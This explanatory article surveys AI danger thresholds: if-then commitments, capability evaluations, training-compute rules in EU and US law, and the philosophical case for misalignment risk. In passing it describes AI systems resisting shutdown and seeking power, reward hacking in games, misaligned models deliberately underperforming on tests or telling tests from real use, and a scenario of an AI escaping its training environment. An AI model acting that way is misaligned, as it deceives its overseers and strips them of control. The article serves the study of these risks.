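# Dangerous advanced AI: the arguments for concern and the capability thresholds proposed as warning points

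## What a danger threshold is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing, programming or working through a scientific problem. The most advanced AI models can do many of these tasks and have improved quickly. Many researchers, companies and governments think such models become seriously dangerous once their abilities pass certain points. A danger threshold is an attempt to define one of those points in advance and specify what should happen when a model reaches it: closer testing, stronger safeguards, or a halt to development.

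Setting the threshold early matters because safeguards can take a long time to build. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also points out that a company with a finished model has strong incentives to conclude that the risk is acceptable. A limit set beforehand makes that conclusion harder to justify.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Like most current AI, it is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and programmers don't write them by hand. During training, the model makes a guess, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next guess better. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and strip out its safety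 training, so many thresholds come with rules to prevent theft of the weights.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for outputs that score well, either with human raters or on an automatic check of whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is right. Developers then often connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory, so it can work through long tasks as an "agent" with little supervision.

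Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Compute is of interest because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, but the relationship is loose. New abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly, and better tools or further training can add to them later, so developers have to test a model to know what it can do.

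### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here to judge whether it has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts current practice into three types. The type that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A "bottleneck" assessment looks for the one skill that experts think a would-be attacker still needs, such as a laboratory technique that a novice lacks. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of the harmful task, or a harmless imitation of it, some with the model and some without.

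A model's uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise the first company policies built on thresholds, describes the ideal uplift experiment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Two groups of determined people with no relevant expertise would try to make and release a real chemical or biological weapon, one with the model and the other with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers approximate it. They can substitute a pathogen that is about as hard to work with but does not spread between humans. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future AI and advise novices by text message, then turn the points where the novices get stuck into quick automated test questions.

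When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were simpler still, consisting of questions about chemistry or biology. A model that fails such tests is unlikely to be much use as an adviser on weapons, but passing them doesn't show that a model would be a good adviser, because advising a struggling novice over several months is much harder than answering questions. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for tests that could "rule in" a danger as well as rule one out.

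A model may score low on a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers tried to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. Scores can also be too high if the model has memorised answers that leaked into its training data. Some developers allow for these errors with a buffer, which means they act when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has reached it.

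### Compute, capability and risk

Proposed thresholds use three measures. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model is presumed to need scrutiny. A capability threshold is a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or society will tolerate.

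Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

People ultimately care about harm, so they would measure risk directly if they could. Compute and capability are proxies for it. More compute tends to mean more capability, and a more capable model could do more damage, but neither step is certain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. How much harm follows depends on who wants to use them, how often, and what stands in the way.

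A small calculation shows how far capability and risk can come apart. **All the numbers in it are invented.** Suppose that a model can help people to carry out a certain kind of attack. Then, roughly:

*added expected harm = people who would try × increase in their chance of success × damage per success*

If 200 people a year would try an attack, the model's help raises each one's chance of success by half a percentage point, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, then the model adds 200 × 0.005 × 1,000, or 1,000, expected deaths a year. The table keeps the model's capability the same and changes only the circumstances.

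| Circumstances (invented) | People who try per year | Increase in chance of success | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 200 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals and monitoring block 95% of the help | 200 | 0.025% | 1,000 | 50 |
| The same, and suppliers' checks on materials stop four in five of the remaining successes | 200 | 0.005% | 1,000 | 10 |
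| Thieves copy the weights and remove the refusals; suppliers' checks remain | 200 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 200 |
| No safeguards, but hardly anyone wants to try | 2 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 10 |

A capability threshold would either allow every row or rule out every row, whereas a risk threshold of 100 expected deaths a year would rule out only the first and fourth.

The formula is crude in at least two ways. First, it treats the attack in this example, which kills 1,000 people once a century, as equal to ten separate deaths every year, though a society may mind the attack more. Regulators who limit fatalities therefore tend to set a separate likelihood limit for each of several levels of severity instead of one limit on the average. Second, the factors affect one another. A model that makes an attack easier may also lead more people to try it. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat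 such factors as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

The larger difficulty with risk thresholds is that nobody knows the actual risk. AI developers don't have a long record of failures to work from, as aviation regulators do, and their models may fail in unprecedented ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges this in explaining why companies mostly use capability thresholds. Risk thresholds also give a company a reason to produce low estimates.

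Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute, which is easy to measure and to forecast before training starts, as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A company would then decide how much risk is tolerable, identify how a model could cause harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its decisions on tests for it. In 2024 they complained that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and seldom how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues found that the thresholds were still largely qualitative. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" describe the right concern, but two honest assessors could apply them differently.

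Measured uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. A developer can compare it with the tools that existed at a fixed date, or with whatever is available now, including rival models. A fixed date gives a steady standard but may hold back a careful company while others continue. A moving comparison can let risk build up gradually, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls "risk creep". In the invented example, ten successive models might each add 0.05 of a percentage point to an attacker's chance of success. Each would look harmless beside its predecessor, but together they would add the full half point.

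### If a model can do X, then do Y

A threshold has no effect unless somebody acts on it. The usual approach is what supporters call an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place.

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper works through an example. The "if" is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no relevant expertise. The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer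 that cannot do this should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, somebody must also make a second judgement, about whether the risk that remains after the safeguards is acceptable. In every row of the table above, the model's ability triggers the commitment, and the last column shows what the person making the second judgement tries to estimate.

Supporters think that people can accept such a promise without agreeing on when, or whether, the dangerous ability will arrive. Someone who believes it will arrive next year expects the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while someone who believes it never will expects little more than some testing, because models without the ability do not need the safeguards. Karnofsky adds that, whatever anyone forecasts, a company that has said publicly what it will need by a certain point has a reason to start work on it. In *Responsible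 Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls this as an original aim of such policies and says that it never required the commitments to be ironclad.

The bargain has weak points, several of which Karnofsky conceded from the start. It turns a dispute about the future into a question of measurement, so it depends on good measurements. In 2025, Open Philanthropy doubted that capability evaluations were mature enough for this role. No test can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so someone who thinks the danger is huge and imminent may find any such bargain too lax. Others may object because they think nobody can usefully weigh an innovation's drawbacks and benefits ahead of time.

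Two competing companies can agree entirely about the danger and still not trust each other to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing in part that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Karnofsky supported the change and now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

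*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly, while development carried on. The promise was invented with hindsight, so nobody broke it. Still, the post identifies the main difficulty, which is that a pause is easy to agree to while the condition seems remote and much harder to accept once a valuable model meets it.

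### Misuse and loss of control

If-then commitments are better suited to sudden, severe harms that somebody could prevent beforehand than to harms that build up through many small incidents. The catastrophes that most thresholds address can happen in two broad ways.

One is misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to do harm. The invented calculation describes this case, where an attacker needs help and safeguards can stand between the attacker and the model.

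The other is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. The usual worry is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. The formula would then replace the number of people who would try with something like the number of occasions on which a model could do serious damage, multiplied by the chance that it acts and nobody stops it. That chance depends on the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so a capability threshold covers only part of the risk. Testing is also harder, because ordinary evaluations rely on a model showing what it can do when given enough elicitation, and a misaligned model might deliberately underperform. Bengio and colleagues reported that models were already distinguishing tests from real use more often.

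The following sections begin with the oldest proposed threshold, a machine more intelligent than people. They then cover the training-compute figures written into law and the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. Next they discuss four particular dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that does AI research, and AI that acts against its developers' intentions. After that they describe proposals to stop or slow development at a set point, and the 2026 proposal to limit pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting unseen text. The last two sections cover how experts weigh these dangers against the benefits they expect, and what the thresholds show as a group.

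## Machines more capable than people: the original argument

The oldest proposed threshold is a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing thought that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control (quoted in a timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

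Good had been working towards this idea for years. Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to match a baby, and a little more to match the baby Newton. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Yet in the 1965 paper he also held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

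Most of the later argument is about that proviso. The section on AI that does AI research covers the separate question of whether self-improvement would accelerate.

### Why a harmless goal may not be safe

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine could be dangerous without anyone giving it a harmful aim. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes tendencies that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". A goal-seeking system would try to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot. It can't win any more games once it is unplugged, so if it wanted to win and understood what unplugging meant, it would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

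*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which have no representation of a power plug. The argument for basic AI drives applies only to a system that models the wider world, including itself, and makes plans in it.

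The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into the form that most critics now address. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A superintelligence might therefore care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks this could be so even if there are objective moral truths, because an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty would make those truths motivate it. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not how likely any particular goal is.

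The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gets more computers.

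Modest goals don't obviously avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, since every check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded and sacrifices nothing it cares about. Bostrom allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of partners, and rivals of similar power could make expansion not worthwhile.

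### Four premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument with four premises:

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves, and will do so.
2. Developers don't know how to make sure that such a system has the goals they intend.
3. For most of the goals it might have instead, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help, so the system would try to do both.
4. A capable enough system that tried to do both against human opposition would prevail.

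If all four are true, then building such a system would probably cost humanity control of its own future.

The first premise assumes only that the human brain is nowhere near a physical limit and that somebody has a reason to build something more capable. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock runs about ten million times faster. A computer can also be far larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. Speed and size are not the same as intelligence, but these advantages make it hard to see why machines would stop at the human level. Companies and governments have a reason to go further because they compete, and more capable systems are worth more to them.

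The second premise assumes that the system has goals. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the debate, cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Carlsmith still expects advanced systems to have goals, because a system that plans towards an objective is useful for complicated work. Developers' enthusiasm for agents since then supports his view.

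An AI system's goals can go wrong in at least two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, a system that earned points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect them instead of trying to win. Or developers may reward the right thing, but the system may learn a goal that matches the reward only during training. Bales and colleagues describe a system that had to collect apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept doing so in places with no monsters, where shields were a waste of effort.

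The fourth premise doesn't require a single genius machine. Bales and colleagues prefer the word "supercapability", meaning great skill at the tasks that are useful for gaining power. Software is easy to copy, so a huge population of merely capable systems might also prevail if they cooperated. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for example by giving AI control of military drones. Carlsmith, however, thinks people might well contain a series of worsening failures and tighten the rules after each one. Some writers point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate.

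Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing researchers on the subject, are close to certain of the whole argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Developers grow a neural network by adjusting its weights rather than designing it, so they cannot choose which goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and produced people who like sweetness enough to invent sweeteners with almost no energy in them. They compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a top chess program, which a human player can predict losing without being able to predict the moves. They also think humanity would get only one attempt, because methods that had worked on weaker systems would have to work the first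 time they were used on a system able to defeat its makers.

The comparison with evolution has a weakness, because nobody steered evolution towards an intended result, while developers control much of the process that produces an AI. Carlsmith makes this point too, but leaves open whether that control is enough.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

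| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
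| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a probability of about 5%. Carlsmith has doubts about the third premise partly because he expects testing to expose many problems, and fear of liability or a public backlash to make companies careful. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the disempowerment of everyone.

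Because the figures multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the answer. Someone who thinks the technology and the incentives are now nearly settled might raise the first two premises to 95% each, which brings the total to 8.9%. If the same person also thinks safe systems are very hard to build and raises the third premise from 40% to 80%, the total is 17.8%. If they instead find alignment fairly easy and lower the third premise to 10%, the total is 2.2%. People who agree that powerful agents are coming disagree mostly about how hard it is to make those agents safe and whether anyone could stop a failure from spreading.

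Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were fresh in mind. By May 2022 it had risen above 10%. Estimates this unstable are poor forecasts, but a critic can use them to identify exactly which step looks wrong.

The method itself may also make the conclusion look too unlikely, a problem Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to put a very high probability on anything, so an argument looks weaker the more steps it is split into. A person who gives every step 80% will get 26% from six steps and 7% from twelve, even if the twelve are the same six, each split in two. People may also judge later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where powerful misaligned systems have already done a trillion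 dollars of damage, the next step might look much more likely than it does now. Finally, the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false.

Carlsmith accepts the last point, treats the 5% as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for other routes to the same catastrophe. Carlsmith replies to the other points that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do need many conditions. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak, as Carlsmith partly admits, because someone who is used to the first answer will tend to choose figures that reproduce it. A better check would be to give the two versions to different people.

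### What the power-seeking theorems prove

For a long time, the support for the third of the four premises, that most goals favour gaining power, came from examples. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They used a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

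In a small example, an agent stands at a fork. On the left is shutdown, a state it can never leave. On the right is a junction from which it can go to any one of three other states and stay there. Only the reward in the final state matters. If any four different rewards are assigned to the four final states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, and one of the other three states gets it in the rest. Going right is therefore optimal for most reward functions, simply because three of the four final states lie that way.

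Turner and colleagues proved general results showing that, under certain conditions, optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open and avoid shutdown. They measure a state's power, roughly, by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of three available outcomes is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, so a state that leads to three outcomes has more power than one that leads to two. However, a move to a state with more power is not always more likely to be optimal, because seeking power can be a detour. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example.

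The first theorems covered only perfectly optimal agents, and no real system is perfectly optimal. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended them to a much wider class of decision procedures. The main requirement is that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the procedure from one outcome to another. If more of the possible outcomes involve gaining power than not, most settings lead the procedure to gain power. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, concluding that they tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. The boat did optimise its reward, with results its designers did not want, but the shield collector had learned something else.

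"Most reward functions" also refers to a mathematical set, and developers don't choose from that set at random. Power in the theorems means having good options, and the agent that goes right at the fork gains it without harming anyone. An argument for catastrophe needs the further premise that the agent can have the options worth having only if people lose them.

### Useful things that an agent may not pursue

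Several philosophers have attacked the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will pursue power". Bostrom includes both claims in his definition of instrumental convergence and says that the first implies the second. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, replies that being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's own goals, but that trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth. Some people answer that a superintelligence would have to give up little to gain power. But Gallow says that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this answer assumes knowledge of the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out.

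Gallow then asks what follows if nobody knows anything about those desires, and imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or a series of choices, three biases appear.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value to Sia of an act with a certain outcome is a single random draw, which may be very high or very low. The value of an uncertain act is an average of several draws, so it is usually closer to the middle. Since the best option in a group is more often one with an extreme value, Sia is more likely to choose an act with a certain outcome. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the chances that Sia chooses each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

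Sia also tends to preserve its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to keep choices open. Suppose ten prizes come up one a day, and Sia can take today's or wait. The first prize is Sia's favourite only one time in ten, so Sia waits nine times in ten. This is close to Turner's fork. But Gallow points out that a bias towards further choices need not favour survival. If the safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, Sia leans towards playing roulette.

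Gallow finds no general bias towards self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the three biases the paper does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. A bias makes an act more likely than its alternatives, but the act may still be very unlikely. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but hardly any of them will pick 500,000,000.

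Even the claim that agents will try to preserve their goals has critics. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby act irrationally, because once the goal is gone, the agent is no longer failing to pursue anything it wants. One reply, from a LessWrong discussion of the paper, is that developers will probably build systems that do care about keeping their present preferences, because humans roughly do and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI that doesn't.

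That reply shifts the discussion from all possible agents to the ones people are likely to build, and I think the argument has to focus on those.

Bales and colleagues object that Gallow's negative results and much of the case for alarm both assume random desires, whereas human intentions, training data and technical limits will all shape a real system's goals. A thesis that is true of most possible goals might therefore not apply to the few that real systems are likely to have.

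The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that only a system able to reflect on its goals would be intelligent enough to threaten humanity. They add that such a system would seek ethical coherence and might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity.

David Thorstad makes a different point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), arguing that a catastrophe requires agents to seek power to an extent that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, not just to seek some power. Most people want money, but few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. A slightly misaligned system might put too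 much value on green tea, but the argument requires one that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment. Thorstad says that no known case of a goal going wrong in training comes close to that.

Thorstad also thinks the classic stories of literal-minded machines don't fit language models well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such a model understands what people mean, but much weaker evidence about what an agent will do when it works for days with little supervision. The section on AI that acts against its developers' intentions covers such cases.

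These objections show that the argument from goals in general is too weak to establish catastrophe as the default outcome, but not that powerful AI would be safe. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty of catastrophe and a much smaller one for Carlsmith's estimate of 5% or 10%. Bales and two colleagues regard the main questions as unsettled. One of those colleagues, Kirk-Giannini, later reassessed the argument in light of the criticisms for MINT's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* and still found cause for serious concern.

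### Why the threshold gives poor warning

Good's threshold would be hard to use as a warning point, even for someone who accepts the whole argument. Good's machine must surpass people at all intellectual activities, so its weakest ability determines when it qualifies, but the danger depends on its strongest abilities, or on a few of them. Carlsmith's definition requires only that a system outperform people at some tasks that bring power. A system that was superb at hacking, persuasion and engineering but wrote poor novels could meet Carlsmith's definition without ever meeting Good's. Machines have always had uneven abilities like this, and they beat the best humans at chess long before they could hold a conversation.

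There is also no agreed scale for measuring how close a system is to the threshold. Carlsmith grants that intelligence has many dimensions but says it can still be compared, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. That works when the gap is large, but a system near the threshold will be better than people at some things and worse at others, so the verdict will depend on how the judge weighs them. Bales and colleagues also question whether levels of intelligence have any structure beyond a ranking from lower to higher. If they don't, it makes no sense to call a system 90% of the way to the threshold, and a developer can't set a safety buffer at that point. Testing one copy of a system also wouldn't measure what a million copies could do together.

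Good behaviour below the threshold might not continue above it. Bostrom's agent cooperates as long as cooperation serves its goal, so its record would look excellent until it expected to do better by other means and stopped cooperating.

The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed the whole argument as untestable, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps disputes about AI risk. The study contrasts this with a specific scenario from Yudkowsky, in which developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, and a system that became aware of its surroundings and could decompile code and find security flaws could escape. Whether or not the scenario is likely, people can test a model for each of those abilities separately, without first deciding whether it is more intelligent than they are.

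## Training compute as a legal threshold

A model must be at least partly trained before developers can test it for particular abilities. Lawmakers wanted a warning point that developers would know about earlier, so between 2023 and 2025 the United States, the European Union, California and New York all chose an amount of training compute as the threshold.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case for using training compute as a legal threshold. Developers have to plan a large training run and reserve the chips for it, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before they train it. The figure is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without learning how the model works. Training compute is also loosely linked with capability. Part of the evidence is research on "scaling laws", which finds that a model's prediction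 errors shrink as its training compute grows, and smaller errors tend to come with greater ability. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts most small companies and universities.

### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. (A model's parameters are mostly its weights.) This gives a simple rule for most large language models:

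*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American threshold of 10^26.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to estimate training compute from hardware use. Developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100s, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second and achieve about half that. At this rate, a training run on 10,000 of them would pass the European threshold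 in 23 days and the American one in just under eight months.

The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, for a model whose true total was slightly above it. This matters little for the largest models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a 30% error corresponds to two or three months of growth.

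Deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written, and the Commission counts the compute used to write that text if it is private. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission doesn't count compute used for failed experiments or safety tests.

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining compute, because later training usually added only about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. Their argument is weaker now. When xAI presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it showed reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, using about as much compute as pretraining. The EU and California both count later training too.

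### The rules and their present status

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, protection of the weights and results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
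| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; with annual revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025, amended March 2026) | 10^26 operations | Broadly the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules forbids training a model above the threshold. Some proposed treaties would, and the section on proposals to stop or slow at a set point covers them.

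President Joe Biden's 2023 order set its main threshold just above the compute used to train the largest models at the time. The largest 2023 model in the data used by *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because models trained on DNA or protein sequences are usually much smaller than language models, and could be dangerous without being able to do much else. President Donald Trump revoked the order on taking office. A second Biden rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, would have used 10^26 FLOP to decide which models' weights needed export controls. The Trump administration abandoned it that May.

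The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a classification that depends on whether their capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

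A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. At the same time, it can argue that the model won't be among the most advanced, for example by forecasting its test scores. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards make a capable model safe. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, and that safeguards are part of how the developer must manage them.

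The European rules apply only to general-purpose models, which the Commission generally takes to mean models that are trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is not covered, however much compute it uses. A specialised biological model might not be covered either, and neither the EU nor the two states have adopted an equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

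Developers had a year to adapt before the Commission could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be liable just for refusing to provide information, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, but the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that it rolled back nothing already in force. Models that were on the market before August 2025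 have until August 2027 to comply.

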